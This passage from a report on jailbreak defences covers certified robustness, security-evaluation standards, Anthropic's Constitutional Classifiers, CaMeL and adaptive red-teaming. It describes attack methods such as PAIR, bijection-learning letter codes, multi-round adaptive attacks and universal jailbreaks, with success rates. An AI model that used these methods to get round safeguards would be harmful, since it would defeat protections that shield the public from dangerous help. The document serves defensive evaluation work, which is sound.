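Image classification offers the most exact precedent. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found a way to prove that no change to a photograph below a certain size will alter the label that a classifier gives it. Their classifier makes many copies of the photograph, adds random noise to each and returns the most common label. If that label wins by a wide margin, a small change to the photograph can't overturn it. The certified radius is the size of change up to which this holds:

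R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p_A is a lower limit on the probability of the winning label, and p_B is an upper limit on the probability of any other label. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

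Suppose σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1. The two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64. On the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, an attacker could shift one pixel by 163, or 100 pixels by 16 each, without changing the label.

This guarantee has the general form given above and holds for every change smaller than R, however the attacker found it. The only uncertainty comes from the random noise, which the defender controls, and Cohen and colleagues accepted a 0.1% chance of error from it. They reported results separately for each radius. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, their best classifiers gave provably stable and correct labels for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. They also proved that their measurements could not support a larger radius than the formula gives.

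Text has no equally good measure of the size of a change, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while a complete rewording can leave it intact. Researchers have still built certificates for language models, mostly by counting edits. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) certifies a model against a limited number of changed elements in the prompt, and reports that its method cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%.

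*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) revises the condition behind SmoothLLM's certificate. In its experiments, attacks succeeded steadily less often as more characters changed, but there was no fixed number of changes at which they stopped working. The revised certificate therefore allows for a small probability, ε, that an attack still works after the changes. This claim is more realistic, but it still depends on the number of characters changed.

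Pratap and colleagues show that such conditions have little to do with ordinary-sounding jailbreaks. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources and tested six defences on six models. One defence, Erase-and-Check, deletes words from the end of a prompt and checks what remains. It is proven to catch a harmful request followed by a short attack string at least as often as its filter would catch the request alone. Against the collected prompts, the attack success rate was exactly the same however many words it deleted. Another defence, a filter for improbable text, flagged none of the 3,000 records in its test. These results don't contradict the proof, because in a fluent role-play the harmful request runs through the whole message, so there is no short string to delete.

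Common Criteria shows how to write a claim when no such formula exists. A product's developer writes a security target, which identifies the part of the product under evaluation, lists the threats to it and describes the attackers, for example by their expertise and resources. The document also states assumptions about the surroundings, such as that users won't write down their passwords. Evaluators accept these assumptions without testing them. The developer can't make assumptions about how the product itself behaves, because evaluators must check that. By the same rule, the developer of a guard classifier could assume that outsiders can't edit the system prompt, but not that the classifier recognises role-play. The standard also forbids presenting an evaluation of one part as an evaluation of the whole product.

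Evaluators of ordinary software can compare a rule, such as "only authorised users may open this file", with the code that enforces it. Nobody can yet predict from a language model's weights how it will respond to every possible wording. Evaluating a guard classifier against a security target would therefore depend much more on tests and the testers' skill in finding attacks.

For automated vehicles, the coverage boundary is called the "operational design domain". BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, defines it as the conditions a driving system is designed for, including weather, place and time of day. The vocabulary entry *operational design domain* gives the example of a system for slow motorway traffic in fair weather. Under the University of York's guidance, *Defining the operating environment*, the maker has to show that the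 vehicle drives safely in those conditions, detects when they no longer hold and then reaches a safe state, perhaps by handing control to a human driver. If the maker can't show that the vehicle is safe enough within the domain, it may need to narrow the domain.

The field also has a standard vocabulary for operating conditions. iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles* describes an international standard that arranges them in a hierarchy and sets a format for writing them down, which should help two readers agree on whether a given road is covered. Descriptions of jailbreaks are less standardized, though the seven families in *Guarding the Guardrails* would be a reasonable start.

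An attacker deliberately looks for whatever the developer left out, whereas a car meets rain by chance. Detecting the boundary is also harder for a language model than for a car. If a filter could reliably recognise unfamiliar attacks, it could block them, and they would hardly be a problem. Some limits are easy to enforce, however. Software can count words and turns, so a developer who has tested messages of up to 2,000 words can reject longer ones, though this inconveniences users with long documents.

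Aircraft makers go further and test beyond the conditions they expect. Certification rules for large airliners start from the limit load, the greatest load engineers expect the structure to meet in service. The structure must normally carry 1.5 times that load for at least three seconds without failing. This margin is meaningful because load is a single quantity, so a wing that survives 150% of a given load should also survive 120% of it. Attacks can't be ranked on a single scale like this, and a filter that withstands an extensive automated search may still miss a plain request in another language. Effort is the closest equivalent to load, so a tester can give attackers 30 attempts per goal instead of the 20 in the claim and measure how much their success rate rises.

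### One defence under several sets of assumptions

Small differences in the claim can change whether a defence is judged to work. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a defence against distillation, in which someone trains a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher". Antidistillation sampling tries to prevent this by altering the teacher's choice of words so that its answers remain useful to readers but are poor training data for the student. In the settings the paper examined, the defence was known to lower the student's accuracy by about 40% while also lowering the teacher's by 20%.

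The original tests assumed an attacker who asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back. Libon and colleagues used the same 5,231 maths problems and the same models but changed what the attacker could do:

- Deleting repetitive passages from the answers before training undid much of the damage to the student. The attacker can do this at home without sending any extra queries, so it was possible even under the original assumptions.
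- With twice as many queries as questions, the attacker could ask again after a wrong answer. At the three weakest of the five settings tested, the student recovered almost fully.
- When the attacker could also choose the first word of each answer, the student's accuracy rose by about five more percentage points. With enough queries, it came close to full recovery at all five settings.

Some commercial services let customers supply the beginning of an answer, and others have removed the feature. A company could buy this defence based on honest tests and get almost no protection from it, because of a setting the tests did not cover. The experiment covers one defence and one set of problems, and the harm is the loss of a trade secret, not a dangerous answer. But the researchers did not try to find the strongest attack, so the defence may be weaker than the experiment shows.

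They propose that every claim about such defences state the number of queries, the number of distinct questions and an "interface profile", which lists what the attacker can send, what the provider does to the answers, and what comes back. They also suggest a query budget for the attacker at least as large as an honest customer would need, given that the defence makes the teacher less accurate and the customer therefore has to ask some questions more than once. Developers should also report results for several kinds of attacker, and test again whenever the interface changes.

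### The UK institute's principles

*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, is the closest thing to an official procedure for claims about jailbreaks. In its five steps, the developer states what the safeguards must achieve, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessment, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. UK AISI wants outside parties to collect some of the evidence or review what the developer has collected.

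A coverage claim belongs mainly in the first step. UK AISI suggests turning each usage policy into a requirement. For example, a ban on using the model for malicious cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from doing so. UK AISI also recommends stating the types of attacker and any assumptions. Without these details, the example is too absolute to test fairly, because a single success by anyone, with any amount of effort, would breach it. With a budget, a definition of success and a tolerated success rate, it becomes a claim that a mitigation could realistically meet.

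UK AISI also separates system safeguards, which protect a model from people who already have access to it, from access safeguards, which keep attackers from getting access. A claim should not mix the two. If most attackers failed only because they couldn't open an account, a low success rate doesn't show what would happen if one of them used a stolen password. The fourth step corresponds to the expiry date, because UK AISI expects new jailbreaks to weaken safeguards that were adequate at release.

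### Claims that are too narrow

A developer could satisfy all of this with a claim that is precise, true and nearly useless. In a well-known example from the history of Common Criteria, evaluators certified Microsoft's Windows 2000 at assurance level 4 in October 2002. According to the validation report from NIAP, the US programme that oversees these evaluations, the product also conformed to NSA's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), a standard set of security requirements.

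The NSA had written that profile for organisations with cooperative, well-managed users who might breach security by accident or in a casual attempt. It isn't meant to protect against determined attacks by hostile, well-funded people. It assumes that administrators are neither careless nor hostile, and that every connected system is under the same management, which was rarely true of computers on the internet.

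Mike Nash, a vice-president at Microsoft, told the public that Windows 2000 had achieved the highest level of evaluation, with the broadest set of real-world scenarios, of any operating system. He added that a rival, Sun Solaris, had a certificate for the same profile but for fewer scenarios. Readers would not have learned from this that the profile excluded serious attackers. *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005), a post on the security blog TaoSecurity, pointed out that the assurance level expresses confidence in the evaluators' conclusions, not the amount of security a product provides. Buyers had to read the profile to learn what security the evaluation covered.

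The evaluators had followed the rules. Under Common Criteria, the developer defines the security problem, though evaluators may catch assumptions that are unrealistic for the type of product. The standard warns that the value of an evaluation depends strongly on how well the developer defines the problem.

The objection is therefore correct that precision alone doesn't make a claim useful. Three measures would help. Developers can print the main exclusions next to the figure rather than only in an annex. Buyers can ask how hard it would be for an attacker to get around the claim's limits. A claim limited to English offers little protection if the chatbot understands 50 languages and translation is free, while a claim that assumes the attacker can't steal the model's weights excludes a much more difficult attack. Developers can also adopt a minimum scope, based on the proposal by Libon and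 colleagues, that assumes an attacker has at least the abilities of an ordinary customer. If customers can upload photographs and talk for an hour, the claim should cover photographs and hour-long conversations, or the developer should explain prominently why it doesn't.

When a claim states its limits, readers can see how narrow it is. Anyone could look up the restrictions in the Windows 2000 profile, and critics could quote them. A vague claim such as "blocks 95% of jailbreaks" may be just as narrow in practice, but readers can't tell.

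### Attackers who ignore the boundary

A more basic objection is that security should account for any attacker. As Jia and colleagues put it, an attacker can use any method and needs only one to work. On this view, a scoped claim gives the developer an excuse to dismiss each new jailbreak as out of scope.

This objection is a good reason not to release a dangerous model based on a narrow claim. UK AISI treats the release decision as a separate step, and a developer who takes that step seriously has to consider everything outside the claim's boundary too. Because of this objection, developers should also normally assume in the claim that the attacker knows how the mitigation works, and let the attacker adapt freely within the budget.

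But the objection doesn't justify a claim to stop all attackers. All 21 of the retested defences did worse than earlier tests had suggested, so an unlimited claim for a filter is almost certainly false. Libon and colleagues argue that a defence with overstated coverage can be worse than none, because it gives false reassurance and discourages the search for something better. Unlimited claims are more plausible for restrictions on tools, and developers should make them where they can. Guard classifiers and refusal training realistically have limits, and customers will discover them after an attack if the developer doesn't write them down.

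A developer is most likely to use a coverage limit as an excuse when it sets the limit after seeing the test results, because it can then exclude any failure. Publishing a dated claim before testing begins prevents this, provided that the developer keeps old versions available. Anyone can then check whether an attack that the developer now calls out of scope was also out of scope when it succeeded.

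## What developers' published claims include and leave out

The whole claim for Filter A fit in one table, but readers often have to piece real claims together from abstracts, appendices and footnotes. Anthropic's claim for Constitutional Classifiers, a pair of guard classifiers that check what users send to Claude and what Claude replies, is one of the more detailed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a protected model without finding a universal jailbreak. It also reports that the classifiers stopped over 95% of automated attacks and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. The abstract gives the hours and the small increase in refusals close together, but they come from two different systems.

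### The harms and attacks in Anthropic's claim

The claim concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a way of prompting, automated or not, that reliably bypasses the safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a domain and gets detailed, specific answers. They focus on universal jailbreaks because they worry most about non-experts who want help with a long technical process, who need answers to almost every question and can't tell a wrong answer from a right one.

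The claim therefore does not cover an attack that works on only a few questions. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, objected at the time that a partial jailbreak would still have revealed worrying gaps in the protection.

A simple calculation in the paper assumes that a non-expert completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with an answer half as detailed. The most successful tester got full detail on six of the ten test questions, so the calculation assumes an attacker gets full detail on 60% of steps and half the detail on the rest. The chance of completing one step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 77%. For a process with 50 steps, the chance of finishing falls from about 1 in 13 with an unprotected model (0.95⁵⁰) to about 1 in 470,000 with the protected one (0.77⁵⁰).

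Sharma and colleagues call the model illustrative. It treats the steps as independent, and real people could recover from some mistakes by asking again. Willison's objection is also much stronger for short processes. Under the same assumptions, the chance of success for three steps falls only from 86% to 46%.

Anthropic defines the harms in a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifiers should block and allow. The published version covers chemical weapons. Under it, the classifiers should block help with acquiring, making, preparing or weaponising the chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most tightly, and help with evading controls on their sale. A language model without refusal training wrote sample questions and answers for each category. Anthropic then translated and reworded the samples, combined them with known jailbreak methods, and trained the classifiers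 on the results.

The published list of requests the classifiers should allow includes school chemistry and cooking, but also hacking into hospitals, building a gun and planning a school shooting. Anthropic wants these classifiers to concentrate on chemical weapons, and relies on Claude's own refusal training to handle other harmful requests. A customer who read only that the classifiers defend against universal jailbreaks would be unlikely to guess this, but could easily check it in the list.

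### Over 3,000 hours of attacks by people

For the human test, Anthropic trained classifiers on a broader CBRN constitution and invited 405 people to attack them, of whom about 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that could get answers to ten CBRN questions. The best estimate of the total effort is 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so the abstract gives the cautious figure of "over 3,000". The estimate relies partly on self-reported hours and may be too high.

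An answer passed if it contained at least half as much of the relevant detail as an unprotected model would give. A language model graded the answers against a list of expected points. None of the 113 jailbreak reports passed on all ten questions, but nine passed on at least seven. Under a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as an unprotected model would give, no report passed on more than five.

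The result therefore depends on how many questions a jailbreak has to answer to count as universal, and how well. If a jailbreak had needed to give only half the detail on most of the questions, nine reports would have qualified. Sharma and colleagues argue that many of the high-scoring answers were less useful than their scores suggest, because testers had learned to score well with very long replies or with questions reworded to sound harmless. That is a reasonable defence of the classifiers, but it also means the marking was a weak point in the test.

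One report appeared to succeed on all ten questions. Anthropic traced it to a software fault that let the model send up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after a classifier had flagged the reply. The researchers didn't count this as a failure of the classifiers, which is fair for a claim about classifiers alone. But a company using Claude would still be exposed to the fault, so a claim meant for customers should also cover the software around the classifiers.

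The prototype's much larger practical problem was that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. The test showed that classifiers can make a universal jailbreak very hard to find when their developer hardly limits false positives, but it did not show that a usable product can do the same.

Anthropic could also have advertised that it blocked 99.5% of attacks, because attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time on a random sample of the testers' prompts with both classifiers running. But the success rate was only about 14% for Claude with refusal training alone and 16% for a version with no safety training. Many testers had probably changed their questions so much that even a fully compliant model would not have given a harmful answer.

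### The 95% figure and what it cost

The system behind the 95% figure used smaller classifiers trained only on the chemical-weapons constitution. Anthropic attacked it with machine-generated prompts based on ten chemical-weapons questions. A held-out set of 5,681 prompts used methods not found among the variations in the classifiers' training data. The model refused over 95% of these prompts with the classifiers and 14% without them.

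These methods were new to the classifiers, but the coverage claim still included them, because Anthropic's definition covers any way of prompting. Anthropic may have used them elsewhere in development, since it used its jailbreak dataset to choose how suspicious a message must look before the classifiers block it. The success rates from this test and the human test aren't comparable, because the two tests marked answers differently. In this test, an answer could count as harmful if it covered a quarter of the expected topics, including at least two harmful ones.

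The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The rise was not statistically significant, though it was more noticeable among questions about chemistry. It was small partly because the classifiers' coverage was narrow. When Anthropic applied the improved method to the broader CBRN constitution, the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic was about 1.74%.

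No single system in the paper combined CBRN coverage, a test by human attackers and a false-positive rate low enough for a product.

### From the public challenge to the 2026 version

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a protected model. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the web page that accompanied the paper, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got it to answer all eight in the first five days, but four participants later did. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak and that another's was a borderline case, partly because that participant had to supply pieces of the last answer.

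The earlier report remained true, since it described what testers had failed to find in a different system. But the challenge ruled out the broader claim that the classifiers stop every universal jailbreak, a claim Anthropic had been careful not to make. Anthropic also points out that, unlike real attackers, participants could use an automatic grader to check quickly whether an answer was good enough, and they faced classifiers that stayed unchanged all week.

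*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the next generation of classifiers and reports weaknesses in the previous one. The earlier output classifier processed only Claude's reply, so it could miss a harmful answer written in code words that made sense only alongside the user's question. The new system evaluates the question and reply together. A probe that takes little compute checks Claude's internal activity on all traffic and sends about 5.5% of that traffic to a stronger classifier. In a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of requests.

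The main measure of robustness also changed. Cunningham and colleagues count "high-risk vulnerabilities", attacks that get at least half the detail an unprotected model would give on more than five of eight CBRN questions. Testers found 13 in the older design over 695,000 attempts, and four of those worked on all eight questions. In the new system, they found one vulnerability over about 198,000 attempts and 1,736 hours, and it didn't work on all eight.

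One discovery is too few to show that the new system is more robust. If both systems had been equally weak, testers would still have found at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities in the new one about 15% of the time by chance, given its share of the attempts. Anthropic also replaced four of the questions and changed the rewards between the two tests.

The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak also depends on the definition. Cunningham and colleagues describe a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the questions in a domain, but in their results they count only attacks that work on all eight questions. The one high-risk vulnerability found in the new system worked on six or seven, so a reader could fairly call it a universal jailbreak under the paper's general definition.

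Results also depend on who does the testing. Participants in the reward programme found no attack on an intermediate version of the system that worked on all eight questions. According to a footnote, experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported the first automated attack known to produce universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. The attack raised average scores on a set of harmful questions from 0% to as much as 68%. The institute says Anthropic designed the classifiers to resist less skilled attackers with smaller budgets. By that standard, a success by government specialists after months of work falls outside what the classifiers were meant to cover. But it counts as a failure within their coverage under Sharma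 and colleagues' definition of a universal jailbreak, which explicitly includes automated methods and sets no limit on the attacker's skill or budget.

### Protection for other harms

Limiting a claim to CBRN weapons matters because developers do not protect their models equally well against other harms. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks*, a December talk, that experts at the UK AI Security Institute took about five hours to break one unnamed model for the biological requests its safeguards were built to stop. They took about ten minutes to break it for other harmful requests. Davies attributes the difference to companies' investment in protecting against a small set of harms.

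These figures are easy to confuse with another comparison by the same team. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes biological misuse tests on two unnamed systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An attack that was already public broke the earlier system in ten minutes, while the later one took over seven hours to break and required a new attack. The talk also compares recent models from different developers, as the table shows.

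| What differed | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Type of harm, on the same model | About 10 minutes for other harms | About 5 hours for biological misuse |
| System, with releases six months apart; biological misuse in both | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Developer, among recent models | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

Davies calls expert time a rough measure. A beginner would probably need far longer to invent the same attacks, but could copy a published one in minutes. The team eventually found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. The UK AI Security Institute reports that coverage can be uneven even within one type of misuse, and that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

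Safeguards still differed widely between developers in July 2026. FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Testers broke the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, while those on GPT-5.6 Sol and the cautiously tuned ones on Claude Fable 5 held. The test covered help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, so it provides no evidence about other misuse, such as fraud or harassment.

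### CaMeL limits its claim by design

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025 to protect agents from prompt injection, restricts what an agent can do with untrusted text, whereas Anthropic's classifiers have to recognise harmful text. One model turns the user's request into a short program without seeing any emails or web pages. A second model, which can't use tools, extracts information from those emails and pages. Ordinary software runs the program. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that this software labels data by origin and applies security rules whenever the program calls a tool.

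Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to the address in a colleague's email. The first model has already written the program, so an instruction hidden in the email can't add a bank payment to it. The email could still supply a false address. The software records that the address came from an untrusted source, so a rule can stop the report from going there or make the agent ask the user first.

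CaMeL's protection therefore covers actions, regardless of how an attacker words an instruction. Narisetty and colleagues report that in the designers' tests on AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection within its threat model succeeded. It also needed nearly three times as much text to and from the models. The benchmark used fixed attacks, but the main argument for CaMeL is its design, which outsiders can inspect. That design protects users only if the rules are sensible and the labels are correct.

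CaMeL's designers explicitly exclude harms that consist only of text from their claims. If a poisoned document leads the agent to write a misleading summary, CaMeL still meets those claims, even though the user may act on the summary. The designers also demonstrated two side channels, which are indirect ways for private data to leak, and concluded that CaMeL is vulnerable to such attacks. They treat whatever the user types as trustworthy, so CaMeL does not protect a user who is tricked into pasting in hostile text.

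Other researchers have found further limits. Some tasks require untrusted text to trigger an action, such as adding a meeting to a calendar when an email asks for one. CaMeL asks the user to approve such actions, but Narisetty and colleagues warn that people who get many requests may start to approve them without thinking. *Operationalizing CaMeL* notes that the programs use a restricted form of Python, which makes them hard to analyse in advance and prevents strong guarantees about where data can flow. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) considers systems with several agents, in which an injection planted in a database can pass from one agent to another.

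In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues proposed a way to test such designs adaptively. Their attacker knows the security rules and can target the data labels, the user's approval or side channels. However, they tested the permission checker Progent in the first run, so that run's low attack success rates are not evidence about CaMeL.

The averages in that run hide large differences between the three simulated workplaces. In one, which involved office tasks such as reading a calendar, no attack succeeded even without a defence. The other two give a better idea of what Progent achieved:

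| Workplace | No defence | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Messaging | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |

The adaptive attack was worded to make a harmful action look routine to the model that updates Progent's permissions. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that this wording also made the agent less likely to follow the instruction, so the low success rates may be partly due to a weak attack. With Progent, the share of tasks that the agent completed under fixed attacks fell from 45% to 27% across all three workplaces, and the agent made about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

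### OpenAI's claim for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published a system card, a safety document, with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The card's summary describes the model as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol", including over longer sequences of steps. OpenAI cites offline tests, internal and external attackers, a repeat of jailbreaks from earlier testing, and new automated attacks. Repeating old jailbreaks helps check that known weaknesses have not returned, but the new attacks are better evidence about weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet.

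A comparison with an earlier model is useful only to readers who know how robust that model was. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI states that it used over 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on one GPU, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. This figure measures OpenAI's effort but doesn't specify how much attacker effort the safeguards should withstand.

Outside tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show why it matters how robustness is measured. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model answered 99% of safe biology prompts but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, while the best models refused over 90%. In FAR.AI's test, however, it was one of the two models whose safeguards held. The two organisations may define dangerous biology differently, and OpenAI could have changed the safeguards before release. SecureBio also counted refusals, whereas FAR.AI estimated what an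 attacker would have to spend on a reliable jailbreak, so "more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol" could refer to either measure.

The final table breaks the four claims into the parts used for Filter A. The CaMeL column follows the account by Narisetty and colleagues, and the GPT-6 Astra column covers only the summary paragraph on jailbreaks.

| Part of the claim | Constitutional Classifiers (2025) | Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026) | CaMeL (2025) | GPT-6 Astra (2026) |
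|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | Two systems, with different classifiers and rules | Four systems; the final one protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent with a custom program runner | Model named |
| Harms | CBRN weapons; detailed rules for chemical weapons | CBRN weapons; rules not printed | Unauthorised actions and data leaks | Not stated |
| Attacks | Any way of prompting that works on the vast majority of questions | Any way of prompting that works on a majority of questions | Instructions in untrusted data | Jailbreaks, including over long sequences of steps |
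| Access and knowledge | Testers knew the design and got some feedback | Testers had practice questions and marking guides | Attacker controls untrusted data but not what the user types | Not stated |
| Effort | Over 3,000 hours of testing; no attacker budget | 1,736 hours of testing; no attacker budget | Not stated | Not stated |
| Success | Half or similar detail, on up to ten questions | Half the detail, on more than five or all of eight questions | The agent carries out the injected task | Not stated |
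| Result | No universal jailbreak in the human test; under 5% success in the automated test | One high-risk vulnerability; none that worked on all eight questions | No successful injection on AgentDojo | More robust than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Cost to users | 44% of traffic refused by the prototype; 0.38 points more refusals in the later system | 0.05% of traffic flagged | 77% of tasks completed, against 84% undefended | Not stated |
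| Exclusions | Other harms, listed in the rules for chemical weapons | No separate list | Text-only harms; side channels remain a known weakness | Not stated |
| Expiry | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

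## Testing inside the boundary

A coverage claim sets a limit for every attack in a class, so testers have to look for the strongest covered attack. Suppose the developer of Filter A tries ten covered attacks. Nine each achieve 2% of the harmful goals, and the tenth achieves 90%. The tenth attack refutes the claim, even though the average is 10.8%, well under the claimed limit of 40%.

A tester can check Filter A's claim in five steps:

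1. List the covered families, which are impersonation, persuasion and combinations of the two, and prepare several attacks from each.
2. Give the attackers everything the claim allows them, including an explanation of how the filter works and 20 attempts at each goal.
3. Let them revise their attacks whenever the filter blocks one.
4. If a judge model does the first round of marking, have chemists and biologists check its verdicts.
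5. Send harmless chemistry and biology questions through the filter at the same settings, and count how many it blocks.

### One attack with many settings

Most automated attacks have settings, such as how often the attacker may revise a prompt, but researchers often publish success rates for only a few settings. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) measured how much this can hide by running two attacks on small open models, using 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark.

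In the PAIR attack, a second language model writes a jailbreak and revises it based on the target model's reply. Maple and colleagues tried nine settings, combining three sets of instructions for the second model with one, two or three rounds. Bijection learning teaches the target model a letter code through examples and then makes the request in that code. Maple and colleagues tried 36 settings of this attack, varying the number of examples and how many letters the code changed.

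They propose two measures to report alongside the best result:

- Variant Sensitivity Measure = (best rate − mean rate) / best rate
- Union Coverage = requests on which at least one setting succeeded / all requests

The Variant Sensitivity Measure is 0 if all settings work equally well and approaches 1 if only one of many works. For PAIR on Mistral-7B, the best setting succeeded on 69% of requests and the mean was 39.7%, so the measure is (69 − 39.7) / 69, or 0.42.

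| Attack and target | Best setting | Mean | Variant Sensitivity Measure | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.42 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

The Union Coverage figures for PAIR combine only the three sets of instructions at three rounds, so all nine settings together might cover more.

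The best single setting for bijection learning on Llama-3.1-8B worked on 17 of the 100 requests, but 43 requests were vulnerable to at least one setting. A developer who saw only the first figure would underestimate the threat, because anyone with 36 attempts could try every setting in turn. A claim that covers attackers with that many attempts also covers this strategy, so the tester should report 43%.

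The mean matters less for a coverage claim because an attacker wouldn't choose a setting at random. But a careless tester might, and against Mistral-7B a random setting of bijection learning would give 16% on average, a fifth of the best result.

On all three models, bijection learning worked best when it left every letter unchanged, so the figures partly reflect how readily small models answer undisguised requests. It is also unclear whether different instructions for PAIR succeed on different requests. With one round on Mistral-7B, the three sets of instructions succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of requests. Together they succeeded on 48%, close to the 49% expected if their successes were independent (1 − 0.81 × 0.83 × 0.76). Running the same instructions three times might have worked just as well.

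### Giving the attacker every round

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) shows what happens when testers stop too early. Its benchmark has 21 scenarios, such as a coding assistant that holds another user's password and must not reveal it. An attacking model writes an input, reads the reply and tries again, for up to 15 rounds. The defending model starts afresh each round. Three models took turns as attacker and defender in 945 contests. The table gives the share of contests that the attacker had won by each round.

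| Rounds counted | Claude Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

The rates were still rising at round 15. Jain and colleagues presented an earlier version of the results at ICML, a machine-learning conference. In that version, the rates were also 0–1% after one round and reached 8.3–19.0% after 15.

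Much of the rise came from the attacker learning from earlier attempts. On three scenarios, an attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while one that was also allowed 15 attempts but couldn't see them or the replies won none of 36.

In another set of contests, the attackers' success rate fell from 57.4% to 31.5% when the defending model could see the earlier rounds. Test conditions therefore have to match the product. If users can open a new chat for every attempt, the attackers in the test should be able to as well.

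Testers should also report each type of attack separately. Jain and colleagues tried a simple mitigation, a paragraph telling the defending model to distrust later additions that contradict the original material. Across six scenarios, the attack success rate fell from 41% to 26%. In two scenarios where the attacker invents an authority, successful attacks fell from 23 in 90 contests to none. In the password scenario, the number stayed at 18 in 45.

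### Telling a strong defence from a weak attacker

GPT-5.4 won 2.9% of contests when it attacked Claude Opus 4.6, while Opus won 14.3% when it attacked its own model. A developer who tested only with GPT-5.4 would have measured a fifth of the rate that another available model could achieve.

Old attacks are a poor substitute for new ones, as the retest of twelve published defences showed. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a 2025 report from a US government centre, describes a test of prompt injection on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers then developed new attacks for that model on one set of tasks and tried them on a separate set, where the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. Attacks that succeed against one model also often fail against others. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful sequences of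 inputs, 67% of the replays succeeded against the original model but only 12% against the other two.

A tester can check the attackers' skill by having them attack a mitigation with a known weakness. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) explains how to use the result. Suppose a team breaks 90% of weak filters and 10% of strong ones. Its failure to break a new filter is then nine times as likely if the filter is strong as if it is weak (0.9 / 0.1). If the team breaks only 10% of weak filters and 1% of strong ones, its failure is just 1.1 times as likely with a strong filter as with a weak one (0.99 / 0.90), which is almost no evidence that the new filter is strong. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build reference models that could serve for this check, but almost none report how often their attacks on those models succeed.

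*ACEA* (2026) is a system that sets attacking and defending models against each other. When the defence blocks a prompt, the system still generates the reply, but uses it only for scoring. The tester can then see whether the attack would have worked without the defence, and avoid crediting a filter for blocking prompts that would have failed anyway.

### Judges that miscount

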